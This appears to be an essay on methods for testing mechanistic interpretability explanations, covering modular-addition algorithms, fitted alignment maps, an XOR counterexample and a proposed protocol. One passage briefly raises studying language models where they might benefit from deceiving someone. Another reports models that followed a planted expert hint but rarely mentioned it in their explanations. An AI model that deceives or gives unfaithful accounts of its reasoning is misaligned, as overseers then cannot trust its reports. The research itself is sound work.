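Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, and *k* converts hours into angles. The Clock score lacks the first factor. Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 all equal 8. The Clock algorithm gives the answer 8 a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.87 and 0. The last score is 0 because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, which puts their midpoint at the centre of the clock, where it has no angle. Trained networks can still answer questions like 1 + 7 because they use several circles with different values of *k*.

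Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish the two algorithms, but the scores can. Attention also helps distinguish them. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes attention as crucial to the Clock algorithm because it makes the multiplication possible. One network in the study had constant attention, and its internal workings did deviate from the Clock algorithm.

Researchers may not always want to make this distinction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. At this level of description, the two networks have the same mechanism, and the difference in their scores doesn't count against that description.

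### Other candidates in artificial networks

Activations that were not used in fitting an explanation could rule out an algorithm that reaches the right answer in a different way from the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where researchers could read an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the object.

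Attention patterns could show which part of the text a model copied from. After A B C A B C A B, a model that copies from the first match and one that copies from the latest will both predict C, but the first model should attend to the earlier C and the second to the later one. A researcher could then patch each C separately to confirm that the model uses what it attends to.

**Responses to new interventions** can distinguish between explanations that fit all the ordinary recordings. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on an area of the mouse's motor cortex that is active in both hemispheres while the animal prepares to move. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or the two might depend on each other. The normal pattern returned quickly after experimenters briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the waiting period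 ended. The results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and help restore the other. The experimenters inferred this from recordings of how neural activity recovered, whereas interpretability researchers usually record only the final output after an ablation.

**Weights** could rule out an explanation that needs a connection the network doesn't have, but they are less useful for confirming an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a small network built by hand to carry out a particular algorithm, and notes that looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it does. Weights can still help fill in a missing step. To check that the Pizza network doubles angles, earlier researchers had listed the outputs of one of its parts for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how that part does the doubling, as a form of numerical integration.

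Training checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, could rule out a mechanism that appears only after the ability it is meant to explain. They also helped Sutter and colleagues show a problem with the most flexible of their alignment maps, which worked even before training. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later. A checkpoint test should probably track the algorithm rather than particular components, because studies that Hu and colleagues review found that algorithms stayed fairly consistent during training even when the components carrying them out changed.

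### What direct access changes

Interpretability researchers don't need a forward model, because they can read activations directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can also repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere in the network. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) observe in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that people still call artificial neural networks black boxes, despite having full access to their components.

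An additional observable is less valuable for an artificial network than in neuroscience, because researchers have direct access to the whole network. A researcher with recordings from a few hundred neurons can get new information from the local field potential (LFP). In an artificial network, the input and the weights already determine every activation, attention pattern and response to an intervention, so researchers can calculate any new observable from them. Adding up the activations in one region to imitate an LFP would only discard information. A new observable is useful only because it makes researchers compare the explanation with something they may have ignored.

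Researchers who can run any experiment still can't run all of them. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, reports that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Yavuz could test every subset of twelve neurons, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Since researchers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible experiments, it makes sense to choose those for which rival explanations predict different results.

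### An explanation is supposed to leave things out

A brain model is a guess about a system that nobody fully knows, so a match with a new kind of recording is usually evidence in the model's favor. An explanation of an artificial network, however, simplifies a system whose parts are all known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself under the paper's formal definition. Such an interpretation would match every observable perfectly without explaining anything.

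The number of observables an explanation matches is therefore a poor measure of its quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation compresses what happens in the network into a form people can understand. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original but no easier to follow.

It seems fairer to test an explanation only on the quantities it is meant to explain. But a researcher could then excuse any failed prediction by calling it a detail the explanation deliberately leaves out. To prevent this, the researcher should state these omissions before running the test.

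Neuroscientists also simplify systems on purpose. Some have reduced detailed simulations of rat cortical neurons to a simple formula for one situation, when an experimenter touches an anaesthetised rat's whisker. The formula uses the location of the active synapses, how recently they were active, and whether the cell has just fired. It predicted the simulated cell's spikes with 97% accuracy, and much the same formula worked for seven cells with different shapes and ion channels.

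This is closer to interpretability than most brain modelling, because the researchers could read every part of the simulated cell. Interpretability researchers could likewise look for the simplest account of a language model in the situations that matter most, such as those in which it might benefit from deceiving someone. But that account may not apply in other situations. Even for the rat neurons, the account needs additional features when the animal actively moves its whiskers.

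### Fixed and fitted maps

A forward model for the LFP depends on the laws of electricity and on the tissue's conductivity, which experimenters can measure separately. An alignment map usually has no such independent basis. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the common method, distributed alignment search, which keeps the network and the proposed algorithm fixed and trains a rotation of the activations until swapping internal values gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. To choose one direction in a space of 1,000 activations, training has to set 999 independent numbers.

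A modeller can also move synapses until the LFP fits, so the contrast isn't absolute. But moving synapses changes a claim about anatomy, which someone could check under a microscope. Independent evidence that a particular rotation is right is harder to find.

The choice of map can also affect where a variable seems to be. Sutter and colleagues studied a small network that judges whether two pairs of inputs both match or both don't. With a linear map, the scores for two of the proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that their variables were hard to find there. With a flexible map, both scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the type of map.

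### An example with XOR

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found perfect maps for two different algorithms in one trained XOR network. A simpler network with hand-chosen weights shows how this can happen.

One way to compute XOR is "OR but not AND". It checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another way is "exactly one of the two". It checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

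| Inputs | Inner variables of "OR but not AND" | Inner variables of "exactly one of the two" | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units. Unit 1 is 1 if at least one input is 1, and unit 2 is 1 if both are. The network answers 1 if unit 1 minus unit 2 is more than 0.5. A researcher decides in advance that unit 1 stands for an algorithm's first inner variable and unit 2 for its second. On the input (1, 1), both units are 1. The algorithm "OR but not AND" predicts this correctly, while the algorithm "exactly one of the two" predicts that both units are 0, so the recording rules it out.

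Fitting the map wouldn't make the wrong algorithm match this network. The hidden units are in the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but "exactly one of the two" needs different values for these inputs, and no map can produce different values from the same state. Sutter and colleagues' proof that a perfect map exists doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable.

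Now add a third hidden unit that copies the first input but has no connection to the output. The network still computes its answers in the same way, but a map for the wrong algorithm now exists:

only the first input is 1 = unit 3 − unit 2

only the second input is 1 = unit 1 − unit 3

For the input (1, 0), the three units are 1, 0 and 1, so the map gives 1 and 0, as the algorithm requires. The map is also correct for the other three inputs, and it passes every interchange intervention if the researcher leaves unit 2 unchanged when swapping the variables. The two variables add up to unit 1 minus unit 2, which determines the network's output. The network outputs 1 if either variable is 1, and 0 if both are 0.

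Both algorithms therefore have perfect interchange intervention accuracy in the same network. Allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem, because this map is linear. Allowing only rotations, as distributed alignment search does, doesn't solve it either, because a rotation whose first two axes are roughly (0.3, −0.7, 0.65) and (0.7, −0.3, −0.65) also gives a perfect score.

The researcher could still rule out the wrong algorithm by using the map chosen in advance or by running a simple ablation. Deleting unit 3 never changes the network's answer, but without that unit, no map can recover the variables of "exactly one of the two". That algorithm depends on information that the network contains but doesn't use. Language models are probably more like the network with three hidden units, since Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost certainly keep all inputs distinguishable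 before training.

Fixing the map in advance can also lead a researcher to reject a correct explanation. If units 1 and 2 were swapped, the same assignment would rule out "OR but not AND" in a network that computes it. The researcher therefore needs independent evidence for the assignment, such as from the network's weights or a separate set of inputs.

### Choosing the type of map from other data

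A researcher can also fit a map but use separate evidence to decide how flexible it may be. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, developed this approach for comparing artificial networks with brains. They find the strictest type of map that does well at predicting one animal's neural responses from another's, and then allow only that type in the comparison.

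They first tried the idea on copies of an artificial network that they had trained from different random starting points. A good map should show that the same layer is similar in two copies and that different layers are not. They measured this with

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is a layer's average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies, and *b* is its average dissimilarity to other layers. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, *s* is 0.75. A more flexible map might reduce them to 0.1 and 0.2. Both matches would look better, but *s* would fall to 0.5 because the layers would be harder to tell apart.

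Matching individual units was too strict and often failed to identify the same layer in another copy of the network. Using a seven-layer network as the map was too flexible and made different layers look alike. The best map undid the copies' known activation function, applied a linear map, and then applied the function again. It predicted responses almost as well as the seven-layer network and separated the layers better.

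Interpretability researchers could similarly allow only the type of map needed to match two copies of a network. This wouldn't have solved the XOR problem, because even a rotation was flexible enough there. But it would give them a reason to choose between linear and non-linear maps, independent of how well their explanation scores.

### How much evidence is enough?

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations should cover several levels. Its example is a language model that completes "The capital of France is". At the highest level, the researcher defines the task as finding the missing part of a fact. The next level is an algorithm, which might increase the scores of words related to France and of words related to capitals, combine the scores, and choose the word with the highest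 total. Below that are the basic operations, such as a memory that detects a pattern and returns the information stored with it. At the lowest level, the researcher identifies the layers that carry out these operations.

Findings at one level limit what can be true at the others. If the memory is in a particular layer, some of the layer's weights should respond strongly to "France", and the weights paired with them should promote facts about France. Vilas and colleagues also want each test to be severe, meaning that a wrong explanation would probably fail it. The prediction should differ from what researchers would expect of an untrained model, and researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism would lead to the same prediction.

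*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar scheme with three levels and concludes that each contributes something the others don't. That is plausible, but neither paper measures how many rival explanations the extra levels rule out. Requiring severe tests seems more important than adding levels, because a wrong explanation can fit the evidence from two levels.

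*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the pragmatic view that prediction and control are enough, because if two theories make the same predictions, including about interventions, it makes no practical difference which is true. It also warns that researchers may claim success on easy substitutes and avoid harder questions about whether an explanation generalises. Output tests may be enough for changing a model's answers to familiar questions, but not for predicting its behaviour in new situations.

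Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes giving each claim its own control. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, always a wrong one. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was included. The models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the expert's choice still influenced the computation that produced the explanation.

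In the strongest case, a direction in one model's activations encoded the expert's choice with an *R*² of 0.95. Changing the activations along this direction had a larger effect than changing them along a comparable random direction. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so that the new direction could not represent the expert's real choice. This direction still produced 61 to 76% of the effect. The proposed measure is therefore

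specificity = effect of the real direction − effect of the control direction

If the real direction shifts a score by 10 and the control shifts it by 7, only the difference of 3 counts as evidence for the claim. A result that fails its control leaves the claim unestablished but doesn't show that it is false, since the model might use the information in a way the experiment missed. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, so that result is hard to interpret.

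Scrambling the labels is a particularly good control for fitted maps, because a map fitted to scrambled labels has the same freedom to fit the data as the real map. But it wouldn't have exposed the wrong XOR algorithm, because that algorithm's variables are present in the activations. The control only tests whether a result is specific to a variable, so researchers still need to compare complete rival mechanisms.

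The number of explanations that pass a test also depends on how much error the test allows. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a simulated network based on a connectome for the smallest groups of neurons that could do a task. Of the smallest groups it found, only one passed with an allowed error of 0.05, but at least three passed with an allowed error of 0.10. Someone who sets the limit after seeing such results can choose whether an explanation looks unique.

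### A proposed test

The following protocol is a proposal that combines these arguments, and it still needs testing as a whole.

1. **State the claim.** The researcher writes down which behaviour the explanation covers, on which inputs, what its internal variables are, and what it leaves out.
2. **Find rivals.** The researcher constructs at least one other explanation that gives the same outputs, then looks for a measurement on which the two disagree. For the XOR algorithms, this could be the hidden units on the input (1, 1). A measurement on which all the rivals agree adds nothing to the test, however impressive the match.
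3. **Fix the map.** The researcher assigns units to variables in advance, or fits the map on one set of inputs and then freezes it. Separate data should determine how flexible the map can be. The researcher also checks by ablation that the map doesn't depend on activations with no effect on the behaviour, like the third hidden unit in the XOR network.
4. **Set the pass marks.** Where several copies of a network exist, the normal variation between them can provide a standard, as the variation between mice did for the model of visual cortex. Otherwise, the researcher chooses a limit and reports whether a stricter or looser one would change the result.
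5. **Run the controls.** The researcher repeats the whole procedure, including any fitting, with scrambled labels, on an untrained network and for each rival explanation.
6. **Test once on new data.** The new data should include a whole category of inputs and at least one type of intervention that played no part in the fitting. The researcher reports each measurement separately, because a high average could hide a failure on the one measurement that separates the rivals.

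Before using the protocol on a language model, researchers should try it on networks with known, planted circuits, testing both the right explanation and wrong ones that reproduce the same outputs. If checks against activations, attention patterns and new interventions rule out few of the wrong explanations, or often rule out the right one, researchers would have little reason to add them to the tests they already use.
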